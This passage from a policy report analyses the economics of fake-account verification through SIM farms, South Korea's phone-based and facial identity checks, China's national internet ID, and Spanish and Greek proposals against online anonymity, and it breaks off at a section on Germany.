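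King Crab could only click, but a language model can now also write the comments, in a different voice for each account. Accounts therefore make up a larger share of an operator's costs than they did in 2018. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge, measured the price of accounts.

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text it a code. Entering the code shows that the user could read a message sent to that number. Vendors run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, and sell the codes they receive to people who want many accounts.

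The Cambridge team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and took prices from four of the ten largest. Over the year ending in July 2025, it recorded the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. Its averages gave more weight to offers with more phone numbers in stock. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the main results.

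The average price by country ranged from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, and was $0.10 in Britain. By platform, it was about $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

A code does not always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. The main reason was that platforms now recognise and block many virtual numbers, while a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. If both vendors charged the same price for every attempt, successful or not, a working account would cost more than four times as much through the first vendor as through the second.

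The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, and they think regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the ID rules, because SIM cards there are also expensive for other reasons. A country that changed its rules while the index was running would provide better evidence. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and Russia has banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, so a ban can apparently disrupt the supply in one country, although vendors in Russia continued to sell numbers from elsewhere.

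SIM rules are also less effective because, as Dek explained, a vendor can use one card on hundreds of platforms. If an ID requirement adds $20 to the price of an illicit SIM, and the vendor uses it to sell verifications on 200 platforms, the rule adds an average of 10 cents to the price of each account. That would double the British price but leave it far below the Japanese price.

The operator can also choose which country's phone number to register with. Someone using a Facebook account registered with a Russian number can argue about an American election, and few readers will know. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number, so a foreign one may give the account away. Over the last 30 days before 61 national elections in the study period, the price of a local verification rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, while the researchers found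 no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The visibility of the numbers probably explains this difference. The increases suggest extra demand for local accounts, though the price data cannot show who was buying or why.

The country labels in the Korean bill would make foreign accounts more visible on platforms other than X, which already has similar labels. But many vendors also sell ways to disguise where an account comes from.

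### What 10,000 accounts cost

Imagine an operator who wants 10,000 accounts active throughout a two-month campaign. If every account lasts for the two months, the operator buys each one once. If platforms find and close accounts after one month on average, the operator has to buy 20,000. In general,

cost = accounts needed × price of each × (length of campaign ÷ average life of an account)

With the study's average prices, and assuming that every verification works, the costs are as follows:

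| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | 10,000 accounts lasting two months | 10,000 accounts lasting one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Britain | $0.10 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 | $5,200 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 | $64,800 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 | $98,600 |

Halving the time an account lasts raises the operator's costs as much as doubling its price. But stricter checks at registration burden every honest user, while better detection mostly affects accounts that behave suspiciously, along with any the site closes by mistake.

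An identity check deters an operator only if it raises the price of an account above what the account is worth to its buyer. A spammer who earns 50 cents from each account over two months and pays 26 cents for an American verification makes a profit of 24 cents. If slightly better detection shortens the account's life to one month, it earns only 25 cents, and the spammer loses a cent on each one.

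A political sponsor may value the same accounts much more highly. If the campaign is worth $100,000 to the sponsor, it can pay up to $10 each for 10,000 lasting accounts. If accounts last only one month, the campaign needs 20,000 of them and the limit falls to $5 each, still slightly more than the Japanese price. A sponsor prepared to spend $1 million could pay $50 for each of the 20,000.

The Korean operations needed fewer accounts than this. At the Japanese price, the 660 Twitter accounts that Newstapa traced would cost about $3,250 today, and Druking's 2,290 about $11,300. Even at $100 each, the intelligence service would have paid $66,000, very little for a national spy agency.

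Some operators can buy likes and comments without having accounts of their own. Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* cites tests in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments on social media. At that rate, Druking's 88.4 million clicks would have cost about €88,000. They might have cost more on a Korean portal, but the figure suggests that like counts are cheap to inflate on platforms where sellers already control large numbers of accounts.

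### Why borrowed and stolen identities limit the price

The prices in the Cambridge study are for control of a phone number, which is weaker evidence of identity than a name checked against a government record. An account that requires a real identity should cost more, since the vendor must find a real person for it. But its price cannot rise far above the cost of borrowing, renting or stealing an account from someone who has already passed the check.

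That cost depends on the operator's connections. Druking led an online community, and members who agreed with him could lend him accounts for free. The intelligence service had its own employees and also paid civilians. A stricter check would not have raised what either operator paid to use a willing supporter's account, because the supporter would have passed the check.

Thieves can supply identities too, such as the names and RRNs stolen from SK Communications in 2011. Some criminals take over real users' computers instead. In 2020, a Seoul court convicted two company heads whose group had planted malware in internet cafes across South Korea and used the computers to rig a portal's search terms (Lee, *Gang Sentenced to Probation in First Trial for Implanting Malware*).

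A strict limit of one account per person would still help, because each lender or stolen identity could provide only one account. To run hundreds of IDs, nine agents would need hundreds of other people, and anyone who knew about the operation could report it. The limit would be less of an obstacle to a volunteer movement with 2,290 loyal members. To stop it, the site would have to detect that the members' verified accounts were coordinated.

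## South Korea's phone-based identity checks since 2012

Identity checks continued after South Korea barred websites from collecting resident registration numbers (RRNs) in August 2012, but outside companies now handle the numbers. A website that wants to know who a user is sends her to a company that may lawfully hold her RRN. That company checks her identity and reports the result. Korean law calls these companies identity verification agencies, and the communications regulator designates them.

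The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) inspects the agencies. According to its briefing for them, *본인확인기관 정기적합성심사 설명회* (2026), its list for 2026 had the three big phone companies, three credit bureaus, four card companies and thirteen issuers of digital certificates, seven of them banks. KISA also said it would start testing some of the agencies' main servers itself because inspectors had often found that an agency's own report on its security weaknesses did not match what they saw on site.

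The credit bureaus issue the i-PIN, an online identity number first trialed in 2006 as a substitute for the RRN. It never became as popular as the phone check. In 2015, attackers fraudulently obtained about 750,000 i-PINs from the government's version of the system.

### One verification by phone

To join an online bookshop that verifies its customers, a user selects her phone company and agrees to its terms. She then enters her name, phone number and the first seven digits of her RRN, and copies some digits from an image to show that she isn't a simple program. The phone company texts her a one-time code, which she must enter before a timer runs out. KISA's training guide *휴대폰을 통한 본인확인서비스 이용방법* (2023) also describes a quicker method, in which she approves the request with a six-digit PIN or a fingerprint in PASS, an identity app from the three phone companies.

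The check shows that somebody who knows her details also controls a phone line in her name. This is better evidence than the old match of name and RRN, which anyone with a stolen list could pass. But her husband could pass the phone check if he had her phone, and the thieves who intercepted KT's confirmation codes in 2025 did not need the handset.

The PASS app shows a user where she has verified her identity, and she can look up the same history on her phone company's website. The list would help her notice an impostor. Her phone company therefore also has a record of the services she has joined, including any where she uses a pseudonym.

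### The code that follows a person between services

The bookshop does not receive her full RRN, but the agency can send it her "connecting information", an 88-byte code that agencies make by encrypting the RRN in a way that nobody should be able to reverse. Each RRN has one such code, according to KISA and the regulator's guide to the system, *연계정보 처리 및 안전조치 등에 관한 안내서* (2025). If the woman later changes her phone number or registers through her bank instead, the bookshop will get the same code and can recognise her.

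A website can therefore refuse a second account to someone who has bought a second phone, which it could not do by checking only the phone number. The real-name law of 2007 did not limit how many accounts a person could have.

The same code also makes it easy to combine records from different services. The woman might buy books under her own name and discuss her divorce on a forum as "bluewhale77", using a different email address for each. If both sites store her connecting information, anyone who obtains both databases can match the codes and find the name and address behind the forum posts without recovering her RRN. She cannot choose a new code, because it comes from her RRN and will stay the same unless the government gives her a new number.

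Under the guide, the code is personal data if the company holding it also has the user's name or can lawfully get it. The code does not identify anybody unless it can be combined with other information. A shop that delivers books, for example, has its customers' names, so anyone who compares its records with the forum's supposedly anonymous ones can identify the forum users who are also its customers.

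Some matching happens without the user's consent. Suppose a public office wants to send a resident an official notice through a licensed electronic delivery service. The office holds her RRN, but the delivery service may not. An agency converts the RRN into connecting information, a code that the delivery service then looks for among its own users. The notice reaches her even if she never told the office that she used the service. Companies began converting RRNs in bulk this way in 2020 under temporary permits, before the law clearly specified when they could use the code.

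An amendment to the Network Act in January 2024 supplied the missing rules. Agencies may create or use the code when a user asks them to verify her, when certain public bodies need it for online services, when a person asks to move her data between organisations, and for electronic notices and personal finance services that the regulator has approved. Anyone who creates or uses it unlawfully risks up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $35,000). A service that receives a code from another service to compare customers must normally delete it after the comparison.

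These rules restrain law-abiding companies but not a thief with two stolen databases. In its 2026 briefing, KISA told agencies that it would allow no use of the code without a legal basis. It also warned them to prepare for a rule, still in a grace period, that requires companies to encrypt codes collected at registration and store them apart from RRNs. A different code for each website would be a stronger defence, but it would break the electronic notices and finance services, which need separate organisations to recognise the same person.

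### Which services have to check

South Korean law requires some services to verify their users. These include banks, phone companies, sites offering material unsuitable for minors, and public bodies that run message boards. The Constitutional Court upheld the requirement for phone companies in 2019.

Private forums and news sites no longer have to verify commenters, but the big portals still choose to check their members. Many online shops use phone verification when people register or pay, and some sites accept it in place of a password. The court's decisions limit what the state can demand but don't prevent portals from asking for the same proof under their own terms, so they make little practical difference to users who want to comment there.

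People without an RRN still have trouble with identity checks. Some agencies cannot verify overseas Koreans who have a domestic residence number instead, because the law is unclear about whether they may. KISA's longer-term plans include an amendment that would let agencies create connecting information from residence numbers and foreigners' registration numbers.

South Korea also has a state-issued mobile ID with the same legal force as a plastic card, which might let people prove who they are online without relying on a phone company. But one ministry runs the ID and another body oversees online verification, and they have yet to connect the two systems. ETNews reported in *세금으로 만든 모바일 신분증, 부처 칸막이에 막혀 '반쪽' 전락* (2026) that a bill to link them was still in committee in November 2026. Most online checks still depend on the phone line having been registered to the right person.

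### The plan to scan every new subscriber's face

Criminals have found ways to get phone lines in other people's names. Koreans call these *daepo* phones, roughly burner phones, because the police trace them to someone other than the user. They are important to voice phishing, in which callers pose as officials, banks or relatives to trick people into sending money.

On 19 December 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that anyone opening a new mobile number would have to pass a face check. It argued that comparing the photo on an identity card with the applicant's live face would stop people from using stolen or forged cards. The Korea Times' *Korea to mandate facial recognition for opening new mobile numbers* links the plan to voice phishing, with 21,588 cases reported by November 2025 and losses of 1.13 trillion won ($760 million), the first time losses had passed one trillion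 won.

A pilot of face recognition for new mobile numbers began on 23 December in the shops of the three big phone companies and through 64 online or telephone sales channels of 43 carriers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea begins trial of mandatory face recognition for new mobile numbers* (2025). Applicants scanned their faces with PASS. Those whose scans failed could still get the phone, because the ministry wanted to study the failures before the official launch on 23 March 2026. Foreign residents' cards would not work with the system until the second half of 2026, according to Commsrisk's *Mandatory Facial Recognition for New SIMs and New Phones in South Korea*.

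The ministry had reason to concentrate on remote sales. It counted 97,399 burner phones in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2023. Customers had opened 92.8 percent of them through budget carriers, which rent capacity on the big companies' networks and sell mostly online. Officials promised that the system would delete the face data as soon as it had compared the images and keep only the result. One official told Financial News, for *Growing Public Concerns Over Introduction of Facial Recognition Authentication* (2025), that this made the check safer than methods that require companies to store RRNs. If the deletion works as promised, a thief who later breaks into a phone company will find no face scans to steal. But many Koreans had just received notices about the Coupang breach, and they had no way to confirm that the data would be deleted.

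### Objections and a retreat

In January 2026, Open Net and four other civil society groups called on the ministry to abandon the plan. They argued that people could not freely consent to a face scan if refusing meant going without a phone. They pointed out that South Korea already registered phones under real names, and blamed voice phishing on the leaked RRNs that help callers sound convincing. Their statement, *Ministry of Science and ICT Must Scrap the Illegal and Human Rights-Violating* (Open Net, 2026), demanded greater liability for companies that lose data and an end to the system of identity verification agencies.

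The National Human Rights Commission objected on 13 March, ten days before the planned launch. Its legal argument was strong because other Korean laws that allow biometric checks mention them explicitly, whereas the Telecommunications Business Act only required customers to show documents such as a resident registration card. The commission also noted that people need a phone for banking and public services, so a mandatory scan would leave them with no real choice. It warned that older and disabled people might find the scan especially difficult. It wanted a clear legal basis, alternatives to the scan, and published results of security inspections.

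The commission also doubted that the policy would work. In a "durability loan", someone short of money opens a phone line in her own name and hands the phone to a lender for cash. She passes the check because her face matches her card. People could also avoid the check by using lines in a company's name. The commission added that deepfakes or people who looked alike might fool the system. Biometric Update's *South Korea urged to review biometric mandate for mobile phone numbers* questioned whether the commission understood the technology well enough to make this last claim, but also noted that outsiders did not know how accurate the chosen system was. Durability loans are the more serious problem, because even a perfect face check would approve the borrower.

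On 20 March the ministry extended the pilot to 30 June, Digital Today reported. Tens of thousands of people had signed a petition against the scans by June, and the privacy regulator, the PIPC, had recommended changes.

The pilot gave the ministry practical reasons to reconsider. In late June, Seo (2026) reported in *"현장 이용률 1%인데"…휴대폰 안면인증 의무화 앞두고 유통현장은 걱정* that only about 1 percent of customers in shops were using the face check and that it recognised 30 to 40 percent of faces. If most honest customers fail the scan, a shop must either lose their business or overlook failures, which also lets impostors through. An official had already warned that old card photos might cause trouble.

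### What customers have to do now

On 30 June the ministry announced that customers could avoid the face scan by using the state's mobile ID app or, if they had no smartphone, by bringing a resident registration transcript issued the same day. Since the new rules took effect on 6 July 2026, anyone opening a new line or moving a number to another carrier has had to show an identity document and pass one additional check, by face scan, mobile ID or transcript (Segye Ilbo, *휴대폰 개통 오늘부터 까다로워진다*, 2026).

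The face scan rules were lenient at first. *휴대폰 안면인증 6일 시행…모바일신분증 대체로 혼란 최소화* (Park Jun-ho, 2026) reports that through October, a shop could activate a phone after a failed scan if it recorded how it had handled the case. Shops began accepting transcripts in July, but the ministry did not plan to have an automatic check for forgeries until September. In *판매점 5곳 중 1곳...휴대전화 안면인증기 도입 저조* (Seo, 2026), a seller at a Seoul electronics market says that one of 31 customers chose the face scan on the first day. This is a tiny sample, but it fits the low use during the pilot.

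Face checks gained an explicit legal basis only on 1 December 2026, when the cabinet approved a decree that authorises them and adds another alternative. After a three-month grace period, customers will be able to combine two private methods, such as a text code, credit card, digital certificate or one-won bank transfer, in which the customer reads back a code the bank sends with the payment. Ahn (2026) reported in *이통3사, 이달부터 '더 저렴한 요금제' 알려준다⋯최적요금제 고지 의무화* that each carrier would choose which methods to support.

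This may reopen the gap that the face check was meant to close. Someone who steals an unlocked phone with a banking app on it might be able to read both the text code and the transfer code, then open another line in the owner's name. A block that carriers have applied by default since 20 November may help more against that crime. It stops anyone from opening further lines in a new customer's name, unless the customer declines the service. People previously had to request the block, so it mostly protected those who already knew about the danger.

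### Did the checks reduce fraud?

The ministry counted 8,584 voice phishing cases from January to August 2026, 49 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, and losses fell by 56 percent to 387.1 billion won. Supporters of face checks might take this as evidence that the checks work.

The timing makes that doubtful. When the Justice Ministry reported on its work on 5 August 2026, cases had fallen for seven months in a row, so most of the decline came before the July launch. The decline overlapped with the pilot, but hardly anyone in the shops was using the scan then, and customers who failed it could still get a phone. The government had also begun a wider campaign against phone scams in August 2025, with tougher penalties for carriers, and a national centre could block suspicious numbers within minutes.

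The number of burner phones seems to have fallen even earlier. The government detected 97,399 in 2024 and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Facial Recognition Required for Mobile Registration to Block Illegal Phones*, about 20,000 in 2025. If officials counted both years the same way, the total dropped by nearly four-fifths before face checks could have had much effect.

None of these figures covers bots or fake accounts, since the ministry was trying to stop scams. A face check could make Korean accounts more expensive for a bot operator by making it harder to get SIM cards with stolen identities. But the operator's suppliers can also pay people to open lines in their own names and hand over the cards.

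### From the website to the phone to the face

South Korea has adopted a new identity check each time the existing one proved weak. Websites used to match a user's name to a resident registration number (RRN), but thieves stole so many of these pairs that a match proved little. Websites then relied on phone companies to verify users, which made a phone line in someone else's name more valuable to criminals. When criminals opened such lines with stolen or forged ID cards, the ministry turned to face checks for customers opening phone lines.

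An impostor who defeats a lower layer gains more than one who fools a single website. With a phone line in a victim's name, he can pass text-message checks on many sites. He may also receive the victim's connecting information, and a site could then mistake him for the victim and let him into her existing account.

Identity checks have also become a greater burden on honest people. People who disliked the old real-name law could stop commenting on news sites, but living without a phone is much harder. They can replace a lost SIM and, since 2017, have been able to ask for a new RRN, but they can't replace their faces. The alternatives announced in June 2026 therefore matter even if they make the system easier to cheat.

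No layer of checks stops a borrower from opening a line in their own name and then selling it. Since 3 December 2026, carriers have had to warn customers that burner phones are illegal. They must also drop any shop where fraudulent contracts made deliberately or through gross negligence reach 0.05 percent (one in 2,000) of all contracts over six months. Carriers that exceed similar limits can lose their licence or have to suspend business without a prior warning. These penalties give shops and carriers a reason to stop ignoring forged cards. They are less likely to affect durability loans, because a shop that carefully checks a genuine customer has done nothing wrong, even if the customer later sells the line.

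## China's real-name rules and national internet ID

South Korea's real-name law lasted five years and never covered more than 167 sites. China has required identity checks on practically all its internet services since 2015 and is still expanding the requirement. Koreans who disliked the checks could move to foreign sites, but the Chinese state blocks most of the big foreign platforms and restricts the VPNs used to reach them. Chinese courts have no power to overturn a national law, whereas Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name law in 2012.

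### From internet cafés to every account

*The Value of Social Media Anonymity* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) dates China's first step toward real-name rules to 2002, when the government began requiring internet cafés to check customers' identity cards. From 2004, universities had to register the users of their message boards. In December 2012, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, required identity checks nationwide for anyone who wanted phone service, internet access or an account they could publish from.

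In February 2015, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced rules requiring services to verify the identity of everyone who registered an account. The rules took effect on 1 March. The Cybersecurity Law, adopted in November 2016 and in force since June 2017, made this a statutory duty and required services to turn away anyone who refused to identify themselves.

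Users could still choose a screen name, so most Chinese accounts are pseudonymous but traceable. But in October 2023, the largest platforms said they would display the real names of people with more than 500,000 followers.

Most platforms check identity indirectly, through a mobile number. Phone companies must register buyers of SIM cards under their real names, so a forum can collect a user's number instead of their name. The police can then get the number from the forum and the name from the phone company. This identifies the person who registered the phone number, but somebody else may be using the account, a problem Chinese officials call "real name, not real person."

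### Enrolling and logging in

Since 15 July 2025, people have had another way to pass these checks. Six government departments, led by the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the CAC, set up a national online identity service under the 16-article *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025) ("the Measures"). A state platform issues each applicant an internet number and an internet certificate. The number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person but contains no readable personal details. The certificate is a digital credential that carries the number and unreadable identity information.

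A university's guide for its students, *国家网络身份证申领流程及操作步骤*, shows how to apply for the national internet ID. The student downloads the state's app and holds her identity card against her phone, which reads the card's chip. She passes a liveness check, and the app compares her face with the photo on her card. She then confirms a phone number registered in her own name and sets an eight-character passcode. An impostor would need the physical card and a way to defeat the face check.

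Tsinghua University lets people use the app to log in to their university accounts. According to its guide, *实名认证功能使用说明*, a user first links her account to her verified identity by scanning a code on the screen and then blinking, turning her head and opening her mouth for the camera. She can then use the app to log in by scanning a code or to reset her password.

### What a platform receives

Under Article 8 of the Measures, if the law requires a shopping site to verify its customers but not to keep their identity documents, the state platform may report only whether a customer passed. If another law requires the site to keep the customer's details, the platform can supply only the necessary details, and only with the customer's consent. Article 7 forbids a connected site from also asking the customer for readable identity details, unless a law requires them or the customer agrees. The platform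 can also identify a user as a minor or an older person so that the site can meet its legal duties to them.

A site that uses the service for log-ins needs more than a "passed" result, because it has to know which account to open. The Measures do not specify what else it receives. If every site received a user's internet number, sites could use it to combine their records, as Korean sites can with connecting information. Zheng Fang, a Tsinghua professor quoted by the Yangcheng Evening News in *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), stresses that each authentication works only once. This stops a thief from reusing a copied log-in but does not prevent sites from matching users.

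The Measures also set no limit on how many accounts one person may open on a site. The 2024 draft described the internet number as corresponding "one to one" with a person, but the final text omits "one to one." A site could use the service to enforce a limit only if it received a stable code for each person.

### The case for a single state service

Officials present the service as a solution to a problem that real-name rules created. Their explanatory note to the draft, *关于起草《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明*, says that platforms cite the real-name requirement to justify collecting and storing too much personal data, and that the service would reduce this. Supporters told the state news agency Xinhua, in an interview translated in The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*, that the state would be checking people against a population database it already had. The slogan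 is that identity data should be "usable but not visible".

The argument has some force, because a platform that never receives names and ID numbers cannot lose them as SK Communications did in 2011. But the benefit is smaller for people who have been online for years, since the Measures do not require platforms to delete the identity data they already hold. A central service would also be a very attractive target for hackers. It must tell users about any breach, but users cannot switch to a more careful provider.

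Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the assumption that personal data is safer with the state than with a company. She argues that people have fewer ways to refuse or resist when the state collects their data. Her essay disappeared from the Chinese internet while The East is Read was preparing a translation.

### What the state can see

For each check, a site connects directly to the state platform, so the platform can record which service requested a check on a person, and when. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a statement by two human rights groups, warns that users give the government access to "their entire digital trail". This goes further than the design implies, because a log of checks would not contain what someone wrote or bought. Officials would still need the site's own records for that,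 but they would know from the log that the person had an account there, even under a pseudonym, without having to ask dozens of companies.

The Chinese police could already trace most accounts through phone numbers, so the national internet ID did not end anonymity. It lets them trace a person across services faster and with less involvement from companies. Zhao feared that easy access to people's "online whereabouts" would lead officials to punish more speech.

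Article 9 of the Measures allows the state platform to use the data only for registering and verifying identities, unless another law or regulation provides for other uses. The platform must delete the data when the law or the user requires it. Article 11 requires the service to tell people what it collects and how long it keeps it, except where the law demands secrecy. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 point out that Chinese authorities often invoke national security against activists, who might never learn that anyone had looked at their data. The Ministry of Public Security and the CAC are responsible for the service and also enforce the Measures, so they decide whether their own service has broken the rules.

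### Could officials cut a person off?

The human rights groups also fear that the state could silence someone everywhere online by revoking one certificate. At present, a person banned from Weibo, a site similar to X, can still post on other platforms. A Tsinghua law professor compared the proposed ID to the Covid health codes, which officials used to restrict people's movements. Weibo then suspended her account.

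Revocation would have this effect only if people had no other way to log in. For now, a person without a certificate can still register by phone. Article 7 requires platforms to give equal service to users who verify themselves by other lawful means, and Article 6 requires government departments and key industries to keep such means available.

A draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published in January 2026 would also let agencies exclude people from services without relying on the new ID. Agencies could blacklist offenders and order companies to restrict the offenders' access. People who opened accounts with false identities could face fines or up to 15 days' detention. Users who failed a renewed check could lose some or all of a service's functions until they passed.

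### How voluntary is it?

By July 2026, 40 million people had obtained an internet ID, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026). Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* had reported about six million around the time the Measures came out. China officially had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), so only about 3.6 percent had enrolled. The service had carried out 280 million authentications, an average of seven per enrolled person.

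People may feel pressure to enrol because the service is convenient and has a growing number of official uses. The ministry counted more than 530 connected apps and sites, including WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty-five laws, regulations and policy documents now mention the service. The technology site IT Home reported in *“网络身份证”新规实施一周年* (2026) that the six largest state-owned banks accept it and that civil service examinations are gradually connecting to it. The 2024 draft assigned promotion of the service to departments responsible for railways, post, health and other services. The final Measures omit that wording and state that promotion should respect people's choice.

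A voluntary system can become hard to avoid without any change in its rules. Article 7's equal-service rule applies only to internet platforms, so a hospital could legally offer a quick scan to people with the ID and a long queue to everyone else. The big platforms have given no public sign yet that they plan to withdraw the phone check.

In November 2026, eleven departments issued rules for a wider identity system, the *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定*. Individuals, companies and industrial machines will be able to register identities on a state-approved blockchain, a shared record that many organisations can check. Holders could then show a particular fact about themselves, such as a qualification. Registration is again voluntary, but the Ministry of Public Security will verify individuals, using the national internet ID among other channels. Whoever verifies people must keep a complete, auditable record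 of the process. Personhood credentials, by contrast, are designed to prevent even the issuer from tracing holders.

### Fewer critics on the stock boards

The best measurements of how a Chinese real-name rule affected speech come from a study of Guba, an investor site with a separate message board for each listed company. Gao and colleagues followed 1,477 companies from 2010 to 2019, before and after the 2015 account rules. The rules applied to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers tested whether more changed at companies that people had discussed heavily in 2014 than at those they had mostly ignored.

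The paper's coefficient implies that the number of posts after the rules was 11.4 percent lower for each doubling of a company's posts in 2014, which is almost exactly one standard deviation in the paper's measure. The paper reports 12.9 percent because its calculation leaves out a minus sign. The posts were also shorter and contained fewer figures and less original material.

The tone changed more than the volume. The share of positive posts exceeded the share of negative ones by an average of 18 percentage points, and each doubling of earlier discussion was associated with a further 26-point increase in that lead after the rules. Before 2015, a high share of negative posts about a company tended to precede disappointing earnings. After the rules, negative posts lost about 78 percent of that predictive power, while positive posts predicted good earnings as well as before. This suggests that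 the rules silenced some people who had accurate negative information about companies.

Such people had reason to be careful. In 2017, a doctor named Tan Qindong questioned online whether a well-known medicinal liquor was toxic. Gao and colleagues report that the police used his registered identity to arrest him for damaging the company's reputation, and that the company withdrew its complaint after he had spent more than three months in detention and his wife had apologised.

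The paper also estimates that each doubling cut a company's market value relative to its assets by 5.02 percent (about 4.8 percent after restoring a dropped minus sign). This estimate is less certain than the change in posts because China's stock market boomed and crashed within months of the new rules, and the crash may have hit shares popular with small investors especially hard. In the five days around the announcement, before the boom and crash, the more discussed companies lost 2.5 percent and the others 1.8 percent. That gap is in the expected direction but much smaller than the paper's estimate.

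The figures for posts also have weaknesses. A company that was in the news in 2014 would have had many posts that year and probably fewer later, regardless of the law. Newspapers' coverage and tone did not change in the same way, which is evidence against a general shift in the media. But regulators were also pressing websites to correct unlawful practices in 2015. If moderators deleted more criticism, the boards would look much the same as if critics had kept quiet.

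One result from Gao and colleagues offers indirect evidence about fake accounts, which they did not try to count. They considered that anonymity might help swindlers who talk up a share and then sell it. If the rules had driven many of these swindlers away, positive posts should have become a better guide to a company's earnings, but they did not.

### Account trading and AI labels

In July 2026, more than a decade after the account rules, the CAC published a draft law against online abuse, the *中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）*. It would restate the duty to verify users. It would also ban abuse carried out through false or bulk registration, illegal account trading, or the use of several accounts for fake clicks, votes and comments, according to a China Central Television report carried by iFeng, *反网络暴力法来了* (2026).

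A proposed ban does not show how common these practices are, and counts of paid posters or rented accounts would be useful. But legislators would have little reason to forbid bulk registration if identity checks had already made it impossible. The Ministry of Public Security concedes that these checks can fail when it promotes the internet ID as a solution to "real name, not real person". A face check at log-in can expose a borrower who has only the password, but not an account owner who is paid to post.

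The draft would use identity checks more selectively than the 2015 rules did. A platform that noticed signs of an abusive campaign would have to verify suspicious accounts again, through the national service or another method. It would also have to limit the spread of the posts and stop its algorithms from recommending them. Repeated checks make rented accounts less reliable because the operator must find the owner each time, but the checks happen only after the platform spots the campaign.

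Besides identity checks, the draft would require platforms to follow existing state rules on labelling AI-generated content, trace abusive material made with AI to its source, and report it. Someone who wants to deceive readers can try to remove the labels or use a model that does not add them.

The November 2026 identity rules also encourage developers to give AI agents digital identities, so that agents from different companies can recognise and trust one another. An honest company might register its booking agent so that an airline's agent would trust it, but a spammer would have no reason to register one.

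## Proposals for identity and age checks in the United States and Europe

Since January 2025, the leaders of Spain, Germany and Greece have called for an end to anonymous social media accounts. They or their allies have cited bots or AI-made falsehoods among their reasons. Legislators in the United States, Britain and Australia have mostly asked for proof that a user is old enough. An age check can be done without revealing a name, but a common method is to show an identity document, and a website has to check adults as well in order to identify children.

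### Spain and Greece: pseudonyms with a name behind them

In January 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that platforms should have to link every account to a European digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds government-backed credentials. Users could keep their pseudonyms, but the authorities could identify them when dealing with a crime, according to *55th World Economic Forum in Davos* (2025), published by the prime minister's office, La Moncloa. Pseudonyms were also traceable under South Korea's 2007 law. A news agency report carried by SpaceDaily listed bots, misinformation, hate speech and harassment among his targets. Two weeks later, in a speech summarised in *Pedro Sánchez advances new initiatives* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, he repeated his aim of ending anonymity.

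His outline would do more against insults than against bots. It ties every account to a person but doesn't limit how many accounts one wallet can open, so a single willing helper could supply hundreds. It also has no rule for people outside the European Union, who have no wallet. Letting them in without one would allow a bot operator to claim to be in Brazil, for example, but excluding them would leave Europeans on a network without users from the rest of the world.

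The plan also conflicts with the EU regulation that created the wallet in 2024. The regulation requires large platforms to accept the wallet when a user asks to log in with it, but using it is voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who decline. Sánchez would need other governments to agree to change these rules. The plan remains a proposal, which he promised to raise with them.

Greece, which will hold national elections in 2027, took up a similar plan in the spring of 2026. People would have to verify their real identities to open or keep an account on a major platform, according to *Greece moves to ban social media anonymity over safety concerns* (2026). Users could still display pseudonyms, according to Tech Newsday's *Greece pushes plan to end anonymous social media accounts* (2026). The digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, complained mainly about people who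 smear others without consequences.

The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, brought AI into the argument when he warned at a conference on disinformation that false stories combined with AI could make an "explosive cocktail", the newspaper To Vima reported. His spokesman, Pavlos Marinakis, cited a survey there in which more than half of respondents admitted they had once believed a false news story. In July, Marinakis again presented identification as an answer to fake news and the dangers of AI, according to SBC TV's *Μαρινάκης ζητά ταυτοποίηση χρηστών στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The survey is good evidence that false stories reach people, but it doesn't show that the stories come from anonymous accounts, since a newspaper or a politician can spread one under a real name.

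Greece can't easily act alone, and Ellada24 quoted an admission that the plan needs a "broader European framework". One reason is a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria. The court held that a member state may not impose general duties on platforms based in another member state, and most big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

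In October 2026, the Greek parliament passed a ban on social media for children under 15. It will apply from 2027, with checks through a state app called Kids Wallet (Amprazis, 2026, *Ψηφίστηκε το μπλόκο στα social media στα παιδιά κάτω των 15 ετών*).

### Germany's dispute over real names

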